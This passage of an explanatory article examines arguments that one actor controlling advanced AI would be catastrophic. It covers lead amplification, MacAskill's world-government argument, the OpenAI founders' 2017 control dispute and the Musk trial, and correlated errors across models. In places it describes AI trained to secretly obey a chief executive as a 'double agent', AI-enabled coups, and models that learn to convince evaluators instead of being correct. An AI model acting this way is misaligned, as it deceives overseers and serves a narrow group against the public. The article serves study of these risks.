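# Arguments that concentrating advanced AI in one actor would be catastrophic

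## What does it mean for one actor to control advanced AI?

Advanced AI is concentrated when one company, government or small group controls the world's most capable AI systems. Some AI researchers, founders of AI companies and political thinkers argue that this would be catastrophic even if the technology worked exactly as its makers intended. Their reasons include the lack of a rival system to catch the dominant system's errors, the risk of tyranny, the permanent rule of one group's values, and the loss of the variety through which societies find out that they are wrong. Opponents answer that a world of many rival AI powers could be worse, or that no single actor is likely to get far enough ahead to gain this control.

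An AI project is a private or public organisation that develops the most capable AI models. It controls a model by holding the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. It also owns or rents the data centres where the model runs, chooses the goals the model should pursue, and trains the model to pursue them. Researchers call success in this training "alignment", and nobody can yet guarantee it. A project in this position can decide who uses the model and for what purposes, and it can keep the best version for itself.

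### Unipolar and multipolar worlds

A world is usually called unipolar if one actor holds decisive control of advanced AI, and multipolar if several independent actors do. The classification can depend on whether one counts companies or states. If three companies in the same country share the lead, the world is multipolar when counting companies, but it may be close to unipolar when counting states, since one government could take command of all three.

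The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a more abstract term, "singleton", as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task) that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and that enforced itself. It may contain many different people and groups with their own aims, as a liberal state does.

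Bostrom thought that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually. He thought its main advantage would be the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and its main danger would be that if it went bad, the whole civilisation would too.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the rest of the world. The holder might not use that lead, whereas a singleton is a world order already in place.

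Control of advanced AI can be concentrated between projects, when one is far ahead of the rest, or within a project, when a few people command it. Either can happen without the other. For example, five companies might have equally advanced AI while a chief executive controls each one, and a single international project might answer to thirty governments.

### How a small lead could become a decisive one

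Many of the arguments against concentration assume that an actor could gain a large lead later without having one today. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs list several ways one actor could come to have much better AI than everyone else. A country or company might pull ahead gradually, with each gain reinforcing the next. Someone might suddenly seize control of AI systems by hacking them, giving them hidden loyalties, or using force or a legal order. Or the gap might open through an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems.

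*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its case for expecting an intelligence explosion on growth rates. It estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Three trends multiply together to drive the growth in AI labour. The computing power used in leading training runs had been rising about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three, and improvements made after the main training run added roughly another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. The product is about 40, which the paper rounds down to "more than 30". While AI does a small share of the world's research, this growth has little effect on the total. Once AI labour rivals human labour,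 total research effort starts to grow at closer to the AI rate, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could then happen in less than a decade. It expects much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies had been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and that their products were fairly interchangeable. But she argued that when progress speeds up, a lead of the same few months becomes a much larger lead in capability.

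A given lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose, as a simple model, that capability doubles every T months and that the follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, L months behind. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. With a lead of three months and a doubling time of twelve, the factor is 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, a difference that many customers would not notice. If capability doubles every month, the same three-month lead gives a factor of 2^3, or 8.

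| Time for capability to double | Leader's factor with a 3-month lead | Leader's factor with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

Among other simplifications, the model holds the lag fixed, although a leader might widen it by buying up scarce chips and a follower might shorten it by copying or theft. Even with a fixed lag, the lead can be temporary. If progress slowed back to one doubling a year, the factor of 8 would fall to 1.19 within three months, as the follower reached the point where the leader slowed down. The advantage lasts only if fast progress continues or if the leader does something with lasting effects before the lead shrinks, such as disabling its rivals.

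It is also unclear what the 8 measures. Capability has no agreed unit, and eight times the research labour need not mean eight times the military strength. How far a research lead becomes a military one depends largely on "takeoff speed", which traditionally means the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms most skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, to superintelligence. Cotra, in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), preferred to measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, materials and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. A company with a software lead of a few months might be able to defeat an army if that figure is fifty, but probably not if it is two or three, unless the company can win by hacking or persuasion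 alone.

Cotra describes a decisive lead in terms of defence. People increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. If one company's AI were vastly better than everyone else's, only that AI could guard against it. If Anthropic had such a lead, for instance, the public might have to rely on its model, Claude, for protection from Claude. Police and armed forces that used the leading company's AI would depend on the company, and if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the AI would in effect be a double agent throughout the state. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. Cotra presented these scenarios as plausible if takeoff is fast, but did not claim that it will be.

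### The first project as a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *AGI and World Government* that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, even if nobody set out to create one. The research organisation Forethought published the note in January 2026 as work in progress.

The argument assumes that alignment succeeds, so it does not concern takeover by misaligned AI systems. Someone has to decide what the first AGI will obey. The most obvious arrangement gives final authority to the governing board of the project that builds it, including authority over any constitution the board writes for the AI. The board then controls the AGI and, through it, the systems that the AGI helps to build. If a large enough intelligence explosion follows, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project has a decisive strategic advantage unless other actors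 step in quickly. In a list he called speculative, MacAskill suggested that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project might also give power back, for instance by releasing its models to everyone, but MacAskill considers it a de facto government because that choice would be its own.

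He said it might not happen because bottlenecks could slow AI progress, competitors could soon catch up, or the effects on the real world could arrive slowly enough for existing governments to cope. In the formula above, bottlenecks lengthen T and fast followers shorten L, and either change reduces the leader's factor. A follower only two weeks behind would trail by a factor of about 1.4 even if capability doubled every month.

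States could also intervene, though this reply is stronger against some projects than others. A company starts with far less force than its own government, which can monitor it and take it over. MacAskill therefore considered a private company the least likely to become a world government. No domestic body can restrain a government's project in the same way, but foreign countries might, by threatening war or withholding components for chip manufacture until they get access to the model weights. A consortium of governments would be even harder to check from outside, since it would have more force and might include the whole chip supply chain. MacAskill still tentatively favoured a consortium of democracies as an interim arrangement, because its members could restrain one another.

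A government that seizes the leading AI project also acquires its lead. This weakens the argument, often made, that we needn't worry about a dominant AI company because the state would intervene. The prospect of intervention is a good reason to doubt that a company would end up ruling the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone would.

The project's internal structure also matters. MacAskill expected a private company's AGI to be aligned by default either to the chief executive, in which case autocracy is likely, or to the company's governance. Even in the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI exists. That could easily lead to an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI systems instead of human supporters to seize a state.

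### The state of competition in December 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, no project currently holds a decisive lead, and commentators seem to disagree about which two companies are in front. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), published on 26 November, gave the two companies' models the same score, 174, and called the companies "neck and neck". It put Anthropic ahead in annualised revenue, at $81 billion to about $70 billion, and in commitments to buy computing power, at $895 billion to $750 billion. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) also counted two leaders after Anthropic's stock market flotation in November, but seems to have meant Anthropic and Google, and described OpenAI as caught in a trap over its valuation.

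The industries that supply these companies are more concentrated than the companies themselves. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Anyone who gained control of those few suppliers could deny chips and computing capacity to every rival project. But as long as the suppliers stay independent, no AI project can expand very far without their cooperation.

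Comparisons of public models may also miss the gap between companies' best models, because the companies have better models that they haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills (2026) that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell, and that staff are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. One such model, a research version of Claude, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented. The motive for holding models back is safety, although an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Holding a model back for any reason gives the company exclusive use of its strongest system, which is the position that worried Cotra in June.

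METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the speed of AI development in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data about models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

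The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is also unclear how far results on tasks with clear answers carry over to messier work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that the underlying pace has barely changed, but the acceleration is hard to deny once the data include internal models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition thus limits what outsiders can learn about who is ahead and by how much.

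For the lead-amplification argument, a doubling of pace is a real but modest step. It halves T, which squares the leader's factor. If capability had been doubling every twelve months, a three-month lead would now give the leader a factor of 1.41 instead of 1.19. To reach 8, progress would have to run twelve times as fast as at the start. Whether the acceleration compounds matters more. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), worked out that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) She also judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had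 met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Well-informed people still disagree about the premise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate Patel hosted in late November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that a plan is needed at either probability.

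### The three steps of the case

One actor could pull far ahead in AI without anything terrible happening. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration therefore has three parts: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Most arguments against concentration have roughly this form, in which an actor gathers power, the power does serious harm, and correction fails. The harm need not be deliberate, since a dominant system with flawed alignment could cause it against its owner's wishes.

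*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states that "Concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment". It also asks for an explanation of how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction break down. Each step needs its own evidence. METR's figures and the reports about unreleased models are relevant to whether power is being concentrated, but they provide almost no evidence about how its holders would behave or whether courts, rivals, employees or voters could still stop them. Those who expect correction to fail point to lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that nobody can change it for a very long time, but that claim also needs separate support.

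Separating these steps matters because the overall risk depends on each of them. As a rough illustration, if there is an even chance that one actor gains decisive power, an even chance that serious harm follows, and an even chance that attempts to correct it then fail, the chance of all three is one in eight. Someone who accepts the first two odds but thinks correction is nearly hopeless against the owner of a superintelligence would put it close to one in four. A critic who thinks a decisive lead is very unlikely will get a small number whatever they believe about tyrants, which is why the dispute about takeoff speed matters so much in a debate that is ostensibly about power.

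Stead and Hobbs treat harmful use as a separate step, so an actor has to exercise its power before there is any harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination implies otherwise, because it holds that people are unfree whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On that account, a single actor that controlled advanced AI would wrong people even if it treated them all well, although that wrong may not amount to a catastrophe.

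## How did fear of an AI dictatorship shape the founding of OpenAI and its rivals?

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worried about unchecked power long before they had any AI that could confer it. In 2015 they feared that Google would build AGI first, since it had bought the leading AI laboratory, DeepMind, the year before. By 2017 some of them had the same fear about a co-founder, Elon Musk. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles many of their emails, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company and on OpenAI's website. Each side had reasons to publish what helped its case, so the selection may be lopsided. But the senders wrote the emails in private, years before the lawsuit, so they weren't trying to persuade a court.

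### A rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", structured so that the technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

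A month later, in an email to Musk, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", the "distributed version of the future" that seemed safest to him. The plan would have spread the benefits of AI widely but left control of it with five people: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all".

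Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* describes court records that include a 2025 deposition in which Musk recalled asking the Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen to people once AGI arrived. Page called him a "speciesist" and described AI as "our successors". Musk came to fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", and he had in mind Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Musk proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind" to signal its opposition to DeepMind.

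This fear shaped OpenAI's public announcement. On 8 December 2015, Musk drafted an opening paragraph that promised to spread AI as broadly as possible, so that its power "is not overly concentrated". About an hour later, Altman revised it to say that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". In February 2016, in an email about salaries, Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

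Hassabis did want a single project, but as a safety measure. The best account of his side is Sebastian Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong forum post, Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought a "singleton" scenario offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis seems to have meant one project rather than one world authority, and he imagined elite scientists working in a secluded research centre. The Wire's review of the book mentions his hope that an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would oversee the last steps to AGI. Such a project would still concentrate AI development, but under a system quite different from one man's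 rule.

OpenAI's founders thought AI would be safer if many people had it. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* arguing that many agents with about the same capabilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk had already received an objection in January from a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers, who warned that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading researcher, partly agreed. He wrote that if AI capabilities jumped suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup". Three weeks after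 OpenAI's launch, the founders had privately given up on sharing the technology when it would matter most.

### The 2017 negotiations over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more computing power than a charity was likely to afford. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 of the chips used for training, while OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and he wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought exclusive access to designs from the chip start-up Cerebras might put it "far ahead of the competition". OpenAI had started as a counterweight to the leading laboratory and was now planning to take the lead itself. Brockman sketched three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and eventually a "Government project", with question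 marks for the date.

The founders disagreed about how much control Musk should have over the for-profit company. Late in August his associate Shivon Zilis told him what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They could accept near-full control by Musk at the start if he gave the company enough of his time, but they wanted a way to overrule him in extreme cases, when everyone else disagreed. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with a guarantee that power over the company would be spread out after the first two or three years. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

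Talks continued anyway. According to messages between Brockman and Zilis in early September, Musk seemed fairly fixed on 50% to 60% of the equity. On 13 September he proposed a board to which he could appoint four directors, with three seats for the other three founders. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to twelve members, or perhaps sixteen if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". With sixteen directors he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He accepted that if all the other directors opposed the founders, "we should probably lose".

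The plan's weakness was its rule for enlarging the board, which required all the existing directors but one to approve a new director. Any two directors could therefore block an addition. Musk's four appointees would be a majority of the first seven directors, and if they voted with him, he could keep the board at seven indefinitely. Nothing in the email suggests that he intended to. But his partners had asked for a guarantee that he would lose control, and the plan made that depend on his consent.

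Brockman and Sutskever made this objection on 20 September, in an email to Musk and Altman with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. But they objected that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected him to keep his power as AGI approached, whatever he intended at the time. They also disagreed with his argument that their ability to leave was their greatest protection, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual.

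They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one, so they told him it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to" when other structures were available. Like Pettit, they objected to the unchecked power itself.

They had doubts about Altman too. They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and they asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier, while Altman had "stood his ground".

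Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. A timeline that OpenAI published while Musk was suing it recounts what came next (OpenAI, 2024). In January 2018 Musk warned that the laboratory was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and proposed moving it into Tesla. The staff did not want to go, and he resigned as co-chair in February. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with capped returns, controlled by the nonprofit. Musk launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

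### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Both sides told the jury they had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's hands, and each accused the other of seeking control, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed out to the lawyers that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company "in the exact same space".

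Altman testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). DW reports that he told the jury Musk had first suggested taking 90% of the equity and had always wanted a majority. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When his co-founders asked what would happen if Musk died while in control, he reportedly answered that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Altman has a stake in the case, and he testified nearly nine years after the events. The 2017 emails support him on the general point that Musk wanted control at the start and that his partners did not trust him to give it up.

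Other exhibits are less flattering to OpenAI's side. Brockman wrote in a private journal that he wanted to "get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" they needed. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for Musk as an expert witness at $5,000 an hour. He told the court that whichever company built AGI first would have a very big advantage and a growing lead, and that this "winner-take-all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. The judge had warned the lawyers that the trial was not about AI safety, so the court never weighed this claim.

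On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide who had betrayed whom. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge accepted the finding, saying a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed his claims. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

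### Sincere fear or a bid for control?

The emails are fairly good evidence that the fear was sincere. Musk complained about DeepMind's philosophy in a private email about pay, where he had little reason to posture. Brockman and Sutskever risked their relationship with Musk, their main funder, over a danger that was hypothetical in 2017, and he left within five months. Without this fear, Musk would probably have controlled OpenAI's for-profit company from the start.

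Each founder mostly feared control by somebody else. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, before he helped found OpenAI to counter it. Altman's first plan for distributed AI gave him a seat on its committee. Mother Jones argues that the founders feared a single ruler but were not really interested in sharing power outside their own circle, and adds that a dozen people who met Musk's moral standards would not amount to a democracy. Governments and the public hardly appear in the 2017 discussions of who should sit on the board.

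The two readings are compatible, because a person can sincerely fear an AI dictator and still think it safer to be in charge himself than to leave control to his rivals. A better test is whether the founders accepted limits on themselves that they could not later remove. By Altman's account, Musk refused such a limit. Altman did work under a nonprofit board that could dismiss him, and the same structure had kept Musk from taking control. The board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

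Founders still warn about concentrated control of AI, usually with a competitor in mind. In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a future in which a handful of companies or people control AI and nobody else has a say. He added that fear of AI escaping human control could help bring this about, because frightened people might agree to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, thought Altman was almost certainly referring to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants governments to regulate AI more strictly. Altman's argument deserves an answer whatever his motive, but OpenAI would gain from lighter regulation and keeps its own most powerful models closed.

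In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) names misuse by large actors as one of five risks to civilisation and warns that it could lead to global totalitarianism. He recommends export controls on advanced hardware and legal limits on AI surveillance. According to Quartz's summary, he also thinks the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race, which includes Anthropic, can be trusted to slow it down.

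### Did the founders make the race worse?

Critics charge that the attempt to prevent one company from dominating AI produced a race that made everyone less safe. Competition began on the day of OpenAI's launch, when Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to his new staff and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted to spend "whatever it takes" on talent to avoid getting "whipped by Deepmind". Mallaby writes that for those who believed in a single project, OpenAI's founding was the Fall. He reports that Hassabis was also angry because Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board, then used what they heard "to double-cross him".

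Amodei and Sutskever both questioned Altman's commitment to safety and later left OpenAI to start their own companies. Because their complaint was mainly about safety, the charge that founders multiplied competitors to fight concentration fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. The effect on the race may have been similar, though. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Hassabis told Mallaby five months later that "this is wartime".

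The main defence is that a race would have happened anyway. Altman assumed this in his first email, and Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Facebook already had 15,000 to 20,000 training chips, at least 25 times as many as OpenAI. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. His LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced, and argues that nuclear treaties show cooperation is possible even between powers more hostile to each other than the United States and China. OpenAI probably brought the race forward, but nobody knows by how much.

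Whether the founders failed on their own terms depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. Suppose Russell is right and the first company to reach AGI takes everything. Adding one equally strong rival would cut Google's chance of winning from near certainty to a half, and adding three would cut it to a quarter, but the chance that somebody wins everything would stay the same. The extra competition would change only who wins and how soon. If followers can keep catching up, new entrants do prevent domination, and the close contest among the leading companies in December 2026 is roughly what OpenAI's founders hoped for in 2015. The founders would still have to show that such a contest is safer than the single careful project that Hassabis wanted.

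## Is one dominant AI system a single point of failure?

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if the whole system fails when that component does. Some critics of concentration think a dominant AI system would be one. If hospitals, banks, power grids and armed forces all ran on one family of models, an undetected alignment error in that family would reach all of them, and no independent system of equal strength would remain to detect or resist it. The argument applies even if the people in charge are careful and well-meaning, because they could still miss a flaw in the system.

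### How one error could reach everything

Developers can't fully predict how a model will behave after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a model can acquire the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the intended goal. In one experiment, feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but did not make them correct more often. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Until then the agent had done what the researchers wanted, so watching it during training would not have revealed the flaw.

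Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a flaw like the coin collector's would be present wherever the model ran, and the same unusual circumstances could trigger it everywhere. If the same model runs the banks and audits them, the audit may well miss errors in the banks' systems.

Cotra described a public that must rely on Claude for protection from Claude. This case is mainly about the power of the company that owns Claude, but it also applies to accidents. If Claude were far stronger than every other system and had a serious flaw, weaker systems might not recognise the harm or be able to stop it, and other copies of Claude would have the same flaw.

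The single-point-of-failure argument is about reliance on one kind of system, which is different from having one owner. A single company could train several quite different models and use them to check one another, while five companies could all build on the same freely available model. A sole owner would still make a single point of failure more likely, because it would tend to reuse the same data, methods and staff across its models.

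### One system compared with five

Suppose each leading AI system has a 10% chance of a serious alignment failure. If the world relies on one system, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If it relies on five systems that fail independently, the chance depends on how many failures the world can survive. If any one failure is fatal, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But if three sound systems could contain two rogue ones, at least three must fail, and the chance of that is 10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5, or about 0.9%.

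Suppose that half of each system's 10% chance of failure comes from a flaw that all five share, such as a mistake in a training method that every company has copied. There is then a 5% chance that all five fail together. If they don't, each still has a just over 5% chance of failing independently. The chance of catastrophe becomes about 27% if any one failure is fatal, and about 5% if it takes at least three failures.

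| Failures needed for catastrophe | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 27% | 10% |
| Two of five | 8% | 7% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

If the five systems share all their flaws, they are as dangerous as one. Shared flaws lower the risk if a single failure is fatal, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong, but raise it if sound systems can contain rogue ones. When catastrophe requires three failures, nearly all of the remaining 5% risk comes from the shared flaw, so adding a sixth or even a twentieth system with the same flaw would hardly reduce it.

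The case for several systems therefore depends on whether the world could survive the failure of one system and on how independent the systems' failures are. Researchers have a good deal of evidence about independence, but most of it comes from wrong answers to test questions.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Software engineers asked a similar question decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output, in the hope that their faults will cancel out. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that separately written versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the programmers had read ambiguous specifications in the same way and used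 similar designs.

In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions make decisions with the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single crop variety can give high yields until one disease attacks every field. Much of the early work was about hiring, because if all employers use the same algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the concern to different products that share components, such as an underlying model.

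It remained unclear whether models from different companies differed enough to avoid the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

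Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. Around 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of that gap is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low with every firm.

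*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more similar as their capability rises. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, excluding the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. In another test, models that graded free-text answers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. As advanced models become harder for people to check, people will probably rely more on other models to do the checking, and those models may have the same blind spots. The study mostly used multiple-choice questions and did not establish what causes the similarity.

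In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger group, asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. However, a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and the people also disagreed with each other on many items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

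In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, where answers are clearly right or wrong. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen infers that all the models fail together on some problems in a way that pairwise comparisons can't capture, and proves that the average correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails. These joint failures resemble the shared flaw in the example above. With only 17 such problems, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

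Even so, at least one model solved almost 95% of the problems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. People who investigated disagreements instead of counting votes would at least have had a warning, which they could not get from a single system.

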